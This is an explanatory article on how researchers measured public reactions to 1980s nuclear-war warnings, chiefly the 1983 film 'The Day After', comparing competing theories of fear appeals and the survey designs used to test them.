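# Measured public effects of nuclear-war fear messaging in the 1980s

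## The warnings of the 1980s and how their effects were measured

In the early 1980s, film-makers, scientists and peace campaigners in the United States and Britain tried to make the public feel the danger of nuclear war. Their warnings were what psychologists call fear appeals, messages that describe a danger vividly to change what people think or do. Some reached tens of millions of people in a single evening, and researchers soon followed with questionnaires. The social psychologist Susan Fiske reported in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) that one American television film alone prompted scores of studies.

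### Why the danger seemed to grow

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union eased during much of the 1970s, when the two countries signed treaties limiting their missiles. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended this. Ronald Reagan campaigned for president in 1980 by charging that Jimmy Carter was soft on communism, and once in office he raised military spending and told the country that the Soviet Union had the greater capacity to wage nuclear war, as the media historian Deron Overpeck (2012) recounts in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* The polling review *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* records that much of the public had found Carter's approach too soft and was, at least initially, much more satisfied with Reagan's.

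US-Soviet tensions were at their worst in 1983. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. Arms talks stalled over American plans to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In early November, by Overpeck's account, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for a real attack. American television viewers heard almost nothing about this episode, according to the historian Aubrey Underwood's *The Apocalypse will be Televised* (2011), so it cannot explain what people told pollsters at the time.

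Officials tried to calm the public but sometimes alarmed people instead. For years, campaigners quoted Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who said that people could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and dirt if there were "enough shovels to go around".

The main warnings came in the following order. The minutes for 1980 and 1981 are those in History Hit's *What is the Doomsday Clock?*

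- 1980: The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock two minutes forward, to seven minutes to midnight. The clock, which first appeared on the magazine's cover in 1947, shows how close its keepers think the world is to catastrophe.
- 1981: The Bulletin moved the clock to four minutes. The Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* gives Afghanistan and Reagan's election as the reasons. In the same year Catholic bishops, Presbyterians and American Baptists endorsed the nuclear freeze, the proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.
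- June 1982: Freeze supporters marched in New York. Overpeck puts the crowd in the hundreds of thousands; Jibreel Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, puts it at over a million.
- 30 October 1983: The astronomer Carl Sagan described nuclear winter in the Sunday supplement *Parade*. This was the prediction that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would darken and cool the Earth and destroy harvests. Sagan presented it to a scientific conference in Washington the next day.
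- 20 November 1983: The ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and the people of Kansas who live through it for a while. Estimates of the audience run from just over 80 million to about 100 million, at least a third of the country.
- The turn of 1984: The clock went to three minutes. In its statement the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1984) cited the arms race and an almost complete breakdown of communication between the superpowers.
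- 1984: Mick Jackson's *Threads* gave British viewers their own drama of nuclear war and its aftermath.
- 1988: The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock back to six minutes after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

### Five things a warning might change

People on all sides expected *The Day After* to have an effect, but they had different effects in mind. Freeze organisers hoped it would bring them recruits. White House officials feared it would hurt their arms policy, while others worried that viewers would despair. A film can produce one of these effects without the others.

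Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds. Researchers measure it by asking people how often they have thought about nuclear war lately, or which problem facing the country they consider most important. Concern is worry about the danger, whether or not the person thinks anyone can prevent it. Fatalism is the belief that the danger is likely and that nothing one can do will prevent it. Action covers letters, donations, petitions, marches and group membership. Policy support is agreement with a particular measure, such as the freeze or a larger defence budget.

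Concern and fatalism are the easiest pair to confuse, since frightened and hopeless people may both call nuclear war terrible. Powell draws on a 1986 study in which Diamond and Bachman analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were neither more nor less likely than others to expect annihilation. Frequent worriers were also more interested in government and readier to take part in politics, while despairing students were less interested and stayed out of politics. A survey with a single item on "nuclear anxiety" would group these students together and might show no link with political activity.

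*Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984) reports a small study in which 370 university students answered the same questionnaire eight days before the film's broadcast and ten days after it. Students who watched the film became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, but their attitudes to arms control did not shift. Those who did not watch showed no significant change in their anxiety about nuclear war or their beliefs about its effects.

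Nelson and Slem's explanation is that an opinion on arms control rests on several beliefs. In their first round of answers, it correlated with views about Soviet intentions, the probability of war and the importance of nuclear superiority, as well as with beliefs about the effects of nuclear weapons. The film addressed those effects but not most of the other subjects. A viewer could be horrified and still think that the Russians would cheat on a treaty, and might then even see the horror as a reason for more missiles.

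Two reasonable measures of salience can give different results. Miller and Quarles (1984) telephoned adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, for *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, and found that watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern. It did not affect how important they rated nuclear war relative to inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad.

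### How researchers looked for effects

*The Day After* dominates the evidence partly because ABC announced the broadcast well ahead, so researchers could question people before it aired. They could not do the same for the freeze movement, which grew over several years and had no set starting date.

The simplest design surveys one group of people before the broadcast and a different group after it. For *Before and After "The Day After"* (1984), Adams and colleagues interviewed 510 people across the country by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before it began, and 418 others once it was over. The short gap left little time for other news to affect the answers. But because the groups contained different people, chance alone could put samples of this size six or seven percentage points apart, so a smaller real change could pass unnoticed. Miller and Quarles had 92 people before and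 232 after, which raises the figure to about twelve points. Newspapers had also been discussing the film for weeks by the evening of the broadcast, so the "before" sample already reflected any effect of that publicity on opinion.

Adams's team conducted interviews and also examined calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The study was published as *Before and after the day after* (1986), by Crossen, Smith and colleagues. Calls and letters measure action better than a survey does, since people find it easy to tell an interviewer that they intend to do something.

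A panel study, such as Nelson and Slem's, questions the same people more than once. It can detect smaller changes because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. The main risk is that the first questionnaire makes people think about the subject and so changes their answers to the second. Nelson and Slem sensibly did not tell the students what the study was for, and waited until after the second round to ask who had seen the film. People also drop out between rounds, and those who do may be the ones who care least about the subject.

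Most researchers also wanted to compare viewers with people who had not watched. A study that compares exposed and unexposed groups without randomly assigning people to them is a quasi-experiment. One weakness of this design is that viewers choose whether to watch. A quasi-experiment in the thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people with a greater sense of control over political events were more likely to watch *The Day After*. A researcher who surveyed viewers only afterwards might have wrongly concluded that the film gave them this sense of control.

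The second weakness, which is harder to correct, is that non-viewers were also exposed to the film's message, because schools, churches, newspapers and campaign groups discussed it so much. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found many changes across the whole sample, whether or not people had watched. Suppose that worry rises by ten points among both viewers and non-viewers. Comparing the two groups would correctly show that the film alone had no effect, but would miss the ten-point effect of the film and its publicity together.

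A comparison group's attitudes can also shift in the opposite direction. Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers grew more negative about nuclear weapons, while the non-viewers unexpectedly became more favourable toward nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the surrounding discussion had made non-viewers think about the subject without the negative influence of the film's images. That is possible, but it is a post hoc explanation, and the researchers acknowledged that most similar studies did not find the same thing.

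Random assignment prevents self-selection because chance decides who sees which message, so the groups should differ at the outset only by luck. Researchers could not assign a national broadcast at random, but they could vary something smaller, such as what people expected of the film before they saw it. Fiske cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues suggesting that the widespread expectation of an upsetting film probably made it more upsetting. Experiments of this kind are usually less realistic. Those in Fiske's review used college students, who represent the public poorly on this subject in particular, since one study she cites found that students reported more distress about nuclear war than their own parents did. Many of the panel studies and quasi-experiments relied on students too.

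The last and oldest design is the repeated poll, in which pollsters put the same question to new samples year after year. John Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* counts some 200 times since 1944 that polling organisations had asked Americans whether they expected a world war. Such a series can cover a whole decade. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* cites Gallup polls in which 52 percent of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more, against 29 percent in 1989. But a series cannot show which event changed people's answers. The loss of the Korean airliner, the *Parade* article and *The Day After*, for example, all fell within twelve weeks of one another.

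Poll results are also hard to compare unless the question stays the same. Overpeck and Underwood both mention a poll from late 1981 in which about three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war. Overpeck says they expected it within a few years, while Underwood says within their lifetimes. They seem to be describing the same poll, but the two versions imply very different states of mind. Powell averages 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 with time limits that range from "the next few years" to none, so his yearly figures can change simply because pollsters asked different questions.

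### The average citizen before the films

Judging whether a warning changed anyone requires a baseline. The best single account of that baseline is Fiske's 1986 review of more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of adults, going back to 1945. Some of the studies postdate the broadcast of *The Day After*, but the main figures on belief come from earlier ones.

Fiske wrote that people thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, but this understates how likely survey respondents thought it was. A sample in Pittsburgh put the chance of one within their lifetimes at a third, on average, and a sample in Chicago put it at a half. Gallup's national figures, which Fiske gives in a note, were closer to an even split: roughly a quarter of Americans called nuclear war very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest called it very likely or had no opinion.

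People had much less doubt about what a nuclear war would mean. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s, which Fiske considered the only major change in belief over four decades. In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but by the 1980s people no longer believed this. When interviewers asked them to describe a nuclear war, they described general ruin, with about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and said more about wrecked buildings than about the dead and injured.

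Americans reported fear and sadness when someone raised the subject of nuclear war, but otherwise seldom thought or worried about it. Fiske compared the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying of it, believes she can do nothing to change the odds, and goes on with her normal life. Seventy-seven percent favoured a mutual nuclear freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education, though most people opposed a freeze by the United States alone. Fiske found that "most people do nothing" about the issue. They did not write to Congress, join or give money to antinuclear groups, or sign petitions.

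Many psychologists of the time thought this calm was unhealthy, but Fiske was more cautious. She pointed out that most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and that these people had a low sense of political efficacy, the belief that their own or shared political action could make a difference. She also warned her colleagues that researchers who worry intensely about nuclear war will tend to assume that everyone else does, or should.

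With 77 percent already in favour of a freeze, a persuasive film had few people left to win over, and many of those were presumably firm opponents. Fiske offers this ceiling effect as one reason why the studies of *The Day After* detected no change in policy preferences. It does not apply to worry or action, because both were low in 1983 and had plenty of room to rise.

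## Five views of what frightening warnings do to the public

Campaigners, psychologists and politicians disagreed about why Americans who expected to die in a nuclear war did so little to prevent one, so they expected different effects from a frightening film or speech. Showing people the danger would seem useful to someone who thought they had never pictured it, but harmful to someone who thought they could not bear to picture it.

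### Vivid warnings move people to act

Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician who had revived the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, gave the best-known frightening speeches of the period. She would describe a nuclear explosion over the place where she was speaking, a method that insiders called the "bombing run" and hundreds of activists copied. In *Stop the Nuclear Madness* (Caldicott, 1986), she told student nurses in Michigan that its purpose was "to shock you into reality", so that they could take in the rest of her talk.

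Caldicott (1984) gave the fullest version of her view in *We the People*, a lecture at Oregon State University three weeks before the 1984 presidential election. She asked her listeners to imagine a twenty-megaton bomb hitting the auditorium. She said it would dig a hole three-quarters of a mile wide, flatten every building within six miles and kill or fatally injure everyone within twenty. She asked them to work out how far away they lived, and then to think of someone they had loved who had died. She said she had now "broken through your psychic numbing", and told them to expect shock and disbelief, then depression, then anger, and finally an acceptance that the world might die, together with a resolve to do everything possible to stop it.

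Caldicott then gave her audience work to do. She read out telephone numbers for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, asked for volunteers for a local candidate for Congress, and told the story of Betty Tuttle, a shy woman who had heard her speak three years earlier. By Caldicott's account, Tuttle registered voters, held public meetings and got her congressman elected by a couple of thousand votes, and he then turned against the MX missile.

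On this view, people do nothing about nuclear war because it is an abstraction to them, and a detailed account of their own town in ruins makes it real. They will then act, as any parent would if their child had leukaemia. Enough such people can change the membership of Congress, which pays for the weapons.

Carl Sagan made a similar case on ABC's panel discussion straight after *The Day After*. Three weeks earlier, in *Parade*, he had urged readers not to give way to denial. On the panel, he told viewers that the country had been "sleepwalking" past the problem for 38 years, according to the transcript published as *Discussion panel held immediately after the broadcast of The Day After* (2016). He compared nuclear weapons with slavery, which people had once thought impossible to abolish, and said that knowledge of the catastrophe could provide the political will.

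People's images of nuclear war were mostly abstract, as Fiske's review found, and those with more concrete images were more likely to be activists. This is only limited support for Caldicott, because activists often hear about burned cities and may have acquired the images that way.

Her stages of grief also make her claim hard to test. She told the audience that it would be normal to lose their appetite and not want to get up in the morning, and that anyone who didn't feel this way should wonder why they were still in denial. Either reaction would seem to prove her right. People who became depressed and stayed that way would count against her claim, but a questionnaire given a week or two after a film cannot distinguish them from people who would later become as energetic as Betty Tuttle.

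### More fear deepens the paralysis

Caldicott's phrase "psychic numbing" came from Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied Hiroshima survivors and later studied how Americans avoided facing nuclear weapons. It means that people stop feeling when a danger is too large to bear. The essay *Mythology and Nuclear Strategy* argues that annihilation overwhelms people almost as soon as they try to grasp it, because they know about the deaths of individuals but have experienced nothing close to that scale.

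Lifton's idea does not settle whether a frightening speech would wake a numb person or numb them further. He saw some value in terrible images. Fiske quotes him describing end-of-the-world visions as the product of an imagination alert to events "which other people have become numb to".

Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that such speeches would make the numbness worse. Their article *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, begins by rejecting two other explanations of why people did nothing. The psychiatrist Robert Winer had blamed apathy, saying the threat felt remote and vague. Sandman and Valenti thought this might have been true five years earlier, but by 1986 polls showed that Americans knew how dire the threat was. They also didn't think terror was holding people back, since inactive adults admitted to little fear.

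Their own explanation was that nobody can stand to be afraid all the time. Some people turn the fear into anger and then activism, while others deny it and carry on as normal. Denial uses up energy that they might have spent on acting. A speech that brings the fear closer makes a numb person work harder to keep it out. Graphic pictures of house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, they wrote, but such pictures are irrelevant to a person whose house is burning, and if that person denies there is a fire, more talk of the danger can only deepen the numbness.

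Sandman and Valenti had to answer research that seemed to contradict them. A 1953 experiment had found that a mild lecture on dental care worked better than a frightening one, but two reviews from the early 1980s concluded that stronger fear appeals were generally more persuasive. Sandman and Valenti replied that these experiments mostly tried to make unconcerned students care about seat belts or tetanus shots. For ethical reasons, hardly anyone had tested fear appeals on people who were already very frightened. The objection is fair, but it does not show what such tests would have found, and Sandman and Valenti called their own position a "wager". It was that the bombing run gave committed activists new energy and startled the apathetic into paying attention, but made terrified and numb people worse. If so, the many activists who credited Caldicott with starting them off were describing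 their own reactions accurately, but those reactions were a poor guide to how the rest of the audience responded.

In place of fear they recommended four things:

- Anger, because it turns attention outward, to those responsible for the arms race, where guilt and depression turn it inward.
- Love, because activists almost all reported that they kept going for the sake of other people.
- Hope, by which they meant confidence in a solution and in one's own contribution to it. They thought the nuclear freeze had drawn in millions of people in 1982 because it offered this, and had lost many of them by 1985 when it no longer did.
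- Action, because behaviour can change feelings as well as follow from them. People who circulate petitions notice that passers-by are readier to read the leaflet after signing than before, apparently because they now want reasons for what they have done. A good first step is therefore easy and public, and feels effective.

Numbness is hard to detect, which is a problem for this view. A numb person reports little worry, but so does a person who is thinking about something else. One of the article's own anecdotes is also ambiguous. Jane Wales, the director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said she knew the time for bombing runs was over when a listener interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" That listener sounds like someone who wants instructions, not someone who is numb.

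### Warnings hardly change political opinions

Political scientists also doubted that a film would change much, because of earlier research on voters. In the 1940s, researchers at Columbia University followed voters through presidential campaigns, expecting newspapers and radio to persuade them, but found very little persuasion. Later studies, including some of television, mostly had similar results. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, describes how this "minimal effects" finding became the consensus, even though the people who ran campaigns never believed it.

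The political psychologists Donald Kinder and David Sears reviewed this research in 1985, and Fiske drew on them to explain why a film about nuclear war should do little to change people's policy preferences. Those preferences come from social groups, lifelong values and traumatic historical events, and friends and family reinforce them. Most people also pay little attention to politics, so new arguments are less likely to change their opinions. On this account, a two-hour television film will not change the mind of a Republican veteran whose reasons for favouring a strong defence have built up over decades.

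The media can still inform people and bring a subject to mind. Fiske added that thinking more about a subject tends to strengthen a person's existing response to it. A film that put nuclear war on everyone's mind could thus make both supporters of the freeze and supporters of the MX missile keener, leaving the national average unchanged.

Bartels's own model helps to show why opinions might resist a powerful message. He treated a person's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion and the message:

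new opinion = w × old opinion + (1 − w) × message

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people are surer of their existing opinion relative to how much the new information tells them. Suppose a woman's support for a freeze is 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, a film argues for it as strongly as possible, at 100, and w is 0.9. Her support rises only to 46. A film that shows a nuclear war without discussing treaties takes no position on the policy, so viewers have little to average with their existing opinion.

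Yet Bartels thought that researchers had underestimated the effects. People answer survey questions carelessly or inconsistently, and he estimated that about 40 percent of the variation in most of the political perceptions he examined was random noise. When he corrected for this in interviews with 758 Americans during the 1980 campaign, the estimated effects of watching television news grew, in some cases roughly doubling. The corrected effects averaged between three and six points on a 100-point scale. The same correction made people's earlier opinions look more stable, which supports Kinder and Sears. Bartels also acknowledged that strong shifts in one direction happened only occasionally. His results concern presidential candidates rather than nuclear weapons, but they are a good reason not to treat every finding of "no effect" in a small survey as proof that there was none.

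### Warnings backfire

Conservatives had their own objections to *The Day After*, and ABC arranged the panel discussion partly to calm the uproar, according to the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin. The host, Ted Koppel, asked Sagan whether the film was an exercise in emotionalism that might cause despair. Sagan answered that a real nuclear war would be much worse, and described the cold and darkness of a nuclear winter and possible human extinction.

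Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, was exasperated. He said that everyone in the room agreed a nuclear war must not happen, and that experts had known the casualty figures for three decades. He thought the hard questions were how to design forces that gave neither side a reason to strike first, and how to handle a crisis. The film had turned the statistics into pictures, he said, and now Sagan was adding that things were even worse. "Are we supposed to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" he asked. He wanted somebody to make a proposal.

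Sagan proposed that the superpowers, which had about 18,000 strategic weapons, go well below the roughly one thousand he considered the threshold for nuclear winter. Kissinger doubted that smaller arsenals were safer. He argued that a country with few weapons would aim them at cities, so the kind of war in the film was most likely when arsenals were smallest.

Kissinger's larger worry was about Moscow. He said that if the Soviet Union believed the United States had "psychologically disarmed itself", the war everyone feared would follow. William F. Buckley, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, also accused the film of trying to "debilitate" the country.

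Kissinger and Buckley feared that the film would work. They thought Americans would lose their nerve, support for nuclear deterrence would fall, and the Soviet leaders would take advantage. This differs from what psychologists call a boomerang effect, in which the audience moves in the opposite direction to the one intended. A poll can show whether the American public lost its nerve, but not whether anyone in the Kremlin drew conclusions from it.

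A true boomerang could happen in several ways, one of which is that frightened people may gather around their leaders. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared before the panel and said the film showed why the public should be "rallying around" the idea of reducing nuclear weapons, which he presented as Reagan's policy. Powell describes a White House plan to encourage this response, with talking points for officials and friendly columnists, a guide for military base commanders and a telephone line for talk shows.

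Viewers may also resent an attempt to manipulate their feelings. Buckley told them that the film's writer wanted people to question the value of defending the country with nuclear weapons, and a viewer who believed him had a reason to resist. Some peace activists also worried about resentment. In 1981 guidelines that Sandman and Valenti quote, Frances Peavey warned against adding more horrifying facts after a film, because people could end up "feeling so violated that they are hostile to the overall message".

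Viewers may also accept everything in the warning and draw the opposite conclusion about policy. When Sagan described nuclear winter, Buckley immediately called it good news, because the Soviets would not launch a first strike if they knew it would destroy them. Sagan, amazed, agreed, but Buckley took this as a reason to trust deterrence, while Sagan wanted to dismantle most of the weapons. When an audience member asked about the nuclear freeze, someone else called out that everything in the film could still happen under a freeze. That was true, and it supports the strongest part of the case for a boomerang, which is that people cannot work out which policy would prevent nuclear war just from knowing how horrible it would be.

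### Fear works when people see something useful to do

Doug Mohr, a graduate student in psychology at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, wanted to explain why few Canadians who supported a multilateral freeze had joined the peace movement. *The Day After* had drawn an enormous audience, and an August 1984 Gallup poll had found 87 percent of Canadians in favour of a freeze. In *Peace Movement Needs To Empower People, Not Just Educate them*, Mohr (1985) argued that people will consider acting only if they believe that the arms race threatens them or those they care about. Even then, he wrote, they will act only if they believe that acting will have an effect.

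Knowing how terrible a nuclear war would be satisfies neither condition. Mohr had surveyed 74 adults in Kitchener-Waterloo the previous summer. Nearly all thought a nuclear war would kill them, but 67 percent thought one unlikely. He blamed press coverage that described the disaster but ignored what might cause it, such as computer failures and missiles too fast to leave time to check a false alarm. None of the remaining third, who thought war likely, had done anything to prevent it. Over 82 percent of the whole sample felt helpless to stop the arms race, while another study had found that 70 percent of peace activists thought they could have an impact.

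These figures are consistent with Mohr's principles but are weak evidence for them. A third of 74 people is about 25, and a random sample that small would contain few activists whatever the reason for inactivity. Activists may also feel effective because they are active. Mohr suggested that their confidence came from knowing how many others were working for peace, which people tend to learn after they join.

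He concluded from the two principles that campaigners should tell the public why war was a real possibility and, in the same message, give them a way to help. He described planned television and radio advertisements in Ontario with a free telephone number that people could ring to find a local group, give money or ask questions. He warned that raising concern without offering a way to help "leaves a person without hope", so education alone might do harm.

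Psychologists divide the belief that one can help into two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. Both are central to protection motivation theory, Ronald Rogers's account of how people respond to threats. Campaigners often encouraged one belief without the other. Anyone could write the letters to Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov that *Parade* suggested beside Sagan's article, but Powell points to the mismatch between a letter and the end of the world. On the ABC panel, Koppel asked Shultz twice whether citizens could do anything besides support the president's policies, and Shultz suggested nothing more specific than paying attention and "registering in".

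Mohr agrees with Caldicott that people must feel the threat as their own, and with Sandman and Valenti that fear alone can do harm. The three positions differ less in practice than in theory. After describing a bombing, Caldicott gave her listeners telephone numbers and told them about an ordinary woman who had succeeded, and she also talked at length about computer errors. If her listeners then canvassed, the cause could have been the images, the instructions or both together. *The Day After* is a better test of the images alone, since the film itself showed the horror and recommended no particular action.

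### Where the views disagree

None of these writers made predictions about all five outcomes, so some entries in the table are inferences from their arguments. The row on backfiring refers to warnings that move opinion in the opposite direction from the one intended, which is different from the fall in support for deterrence that Kissinger and Buckley expected.

| What warnings do | Salience | Concern | Fatalism | Action | Policy support |
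|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise | Rises and stays high | Rises | May rise at first, then falls | Rises | Moves towards disarmament |
| Numb | Rises briefly, then people avoid the subject | Reported worry stays flat or falls among the already frightened | Rises | Falls, except among the committed | Little change |
| Hardly move opinion | Rises for a while | Existing feelings grow stronger | Little change | Little change | Little change on average |
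| Backfire | Rises | Rises | No clear prediction | Opponents of the message become more active | Moves towards leaders or a stronger defence |
| Depend on efficacy | Rises | Rises | Rises among people who feel helpless | Rises only among people who see a useful step | No clear prediction |

Higher salience straight after a broadcast would tell us almost nothing, because everyone expected it. Four other questions separate the views better.

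Caldicott would expect a vivid warning to push people who were already afraid into action, while Sandman and Valenti would expect it to push them into avoidance. An average across the whole public could hide both reactions.

Another question is whether hopelessness rose along with worry, and how long it lasted. Caldicott expected people to go through a period of depression before they acted, so only a follow-up some months later could show whether they went on to act.

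Mohr's argument implies that fear and efficacy work together, so a frightening film should move confident people to act and leave helpless ones worse off. But confident people might be more active whether or not anyone has frightened them. Sandman and Valenti cite a review by Stephen Sutton that found strong evidence that people prefer solutions they think will work, but inconsistent evidence that such solutions help them tolerate more fear.

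Average support for a policy could stay the same because most people kept their views, as Kinder and Sears would expect, or because a film turned some viewers towards the freeze and an equal number towards the MX missile. Only a panel study, which questions the same people more than once, can show which happened.

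## Whether The Day After changed American opinion

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film showing what Soviet missiles would do to Kansas City and the nearby university town of Lawrence. According to Overpeck, its director, Nicholas Meyer, had told journalists that he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". More than sixty million people watched. The film disturbed many of them and got them thinking about nuclear war, but researchers found almost no change in opinion on the nuclear freeze, disarmament or defence spending.

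### The broadcast and its audience

The film opens with a surgeon who divides his time between Kansas City and Lawrence, and a farm family preparing for a daughter's wedding, while a crisis over Berlin worsens in the news. Then American missiles rise from silos among the farms, and the people who see them know that Soviet missiles are coming. The survivors lose their hair and crowd around a hospital that cannot treat them. A closing caption warns that a real war would be worse. The film leaves it unclear which side fired first, and none of its characters argues for or against nuclear weapons.

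ABC insisted that the film was not political. Brandon Stoddard, the executive who conceived it, told *Time* that its only message was that nuclear war is horrible, which he called "a very safe statement". Few people on either side believed him. Freeze groups obtained pirated copies, organised viewing parties and sent local branches kits with sample discussion questions. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. *Newsweek* and *TV Guide* put the film on their covers, some psychiatrists said that nobody should watch it alone, and the National Education Association issued its first "parent advisory", according to Powell.

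Activists had licensed the telephone number 800-NUCLEAR and planned to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards. The network did air a panel discussion, *Viewpoint*, immediately after the film. Its rating was 31.8, more than two-thirds of the film's, so many viewers heard Shultz, Sagan and Kissinger interpret what they had just seen.

Estimates of the film's audience differ by about 20 million people, probably because they count different things. The ratings company measured households. The film had a rating of 46, meaning that 46 percent of the country's roughly 84 million homes with a television tuned in, or between 38 and 39 million homes. Its share was 62, meaning that 62 percent of the homes with a set on at the time were watching it. The 1986 article by Adams and colleagues gives a figure of "over 80 million" viewers, or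 about two per home. A figure of 100 million would mean 2.6 per home, which is nearly everyone in an average household, including small children. The higher figure probably includes people who watched only part of the film, since Lawrence Laurent wrote in Television Quarterly (1984) that about 100 million people saw "all or some part" of it.

People still misread these figures. *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (Physicians for Social Responsibility, 2018) correctly describes the audience as nearly two-thirds of those watching television that night, a much smaller group than two-thirds of the country. It also credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". Many people expected that in 1983, but the surveys give little support for it.

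### How the White House prepared

Kevin Hopkins, who directed the White House Office of Policy Information, saw *The Day After* on 2 November. In a memo the next day to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's senior advisers, he called the film "well-done and powerful" and said it could significantly affect public opinion (Hopkins, 1983). He wanted Reagan to watch the film and then speak on television for five minutes immediately before the broadcast. He reasoned that a speech then would reach nearly everyone about to watch, while one earlier in the week might enlarge the film's audience.

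Hopkins enclosed a draft of the speech. In it, Reagan would have told viewers that they must not let horror turn into "feelings of helplessness or despair". He would have described his proposals to cut missiles, blamed the Soviet Union for the lack of an agreement, and offered hope of a defence that could intercept missiles in flight. He would also have said that everything in the film could happen under a nuclear freeze, because a freeze would leave thousands of warheads in place.

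Hopkins also drafted a newspaper article for supporters of a strong defence. He thought the freeze movement hoped to terrify the public into demanding a halt to the American weapons programme, and that it "may well succeed, at least partially". He therefore advised his own side against most of what conservatives were already doing. They should not mock the dialogue, attack ABC, complain of bias, deny that nuclear war was possible or quarrel with Sagan about the climate, because anyone who had just watched people turn into skeletons would find such points petty. Instead, they should agree that nuclear war was a horror nobody could win, and then argue about how to prevent it.

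Reagan did not give the speech, but the administration made much the same argument by other means. Two days before the broadcast, aides gave the press an 18-page booklet called "President Reagan on Peace, Arms Reduction and Deterrence". Shultz went on ABC as soon as the film ended. Two days later Reagan called the film "well-handled" and said it had told people nothing new, since the horror of nuclear war was "why we're doing what we're doing". Any estimate of the film's effect on opinions of Reagan has to allow for this campaign, which reached many of the same people on the same night.

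### Calls, letters and quiet hotlines

Doctors and counsellors had prepared for a wave of distress. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their appointments for the following day, and several cities had telephone hotlines ready, but most of the lines stayed quiet. An operator in the Washington area said that people seemed to have had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one". Overpeck found that newspapers still tended to open with the most upset viewers, even when the same articles described just as many calm ones. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), based on a random telephone survey of parents on the following night, concluded that the film had not been very upsetting overall.

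In a 1985 article for *American Psychologist*, Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak compared the expected reaction to the film with the actual one. Fiske reports that they found no flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. This seems to conflict with Overpeck's account that thousands of people telephoned after the film and that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given the size of the audience. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, mostly favourable, or one for every 80,000 to 100,000 viewers.

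The White House operators recorded calls on a printed form, and the completed sheets survive in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983). Operators were to begin by telling callers that nothing was more important to the president "than his work to prevent nuclear war". The form then had a question about whether Reagan was "on the right track in trying to reduce the number of Nuclear Weapons". It also had three categories for callers' comments: opposition to nuclear war with support for the president's efforts, opposition to both nuclear war and the president, and fear caused by the film.

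The White House call sheets do not reliably measure public opinion. The question was worded as if Reagan was trying to reduce nuclear weapons, which his critics disputed, and callers heard a sentence praising him before they answered. The form had no category for people who wanted a freeze. Because callers chose to ring the White House, even an accurate count would describe only people who felt strongly and had some hope that an official would listen. The sheets are better evidence that the staff who designed them expected fear to be one of the main reactions and wanted to record it.

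More people than usual contacted antinuclear groups after the film. Fiske cites several studies, including those by Schofield and Pavelchak and by Stuart Oskamp and colleagues, which found that viewers rang Physicians for Social Responsibility, other organisations and a toll-free antinuclear number they had seen on television. Most callers wanted information and did not offer to do anything. This is the best evidence that the film affected behaviour at all, and calling was a small, easy step that was available to viewers. The researchers could not tell how many callers later joined a group, wrote to a member of Congress or gave money.

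### What pollsters found on the night

Adams and colleagues conducted the fastest of the main studies, a national telephone survey completed on the evening of the broadcast. They asked about defence spending, a mutual freeze, unilateral disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and whether people felt able to influence questions of war and peace. None of the answers differed significantly between people interviewed before the film and those interviewed after it. Adjusting for age, education, sex and party made no important difference.

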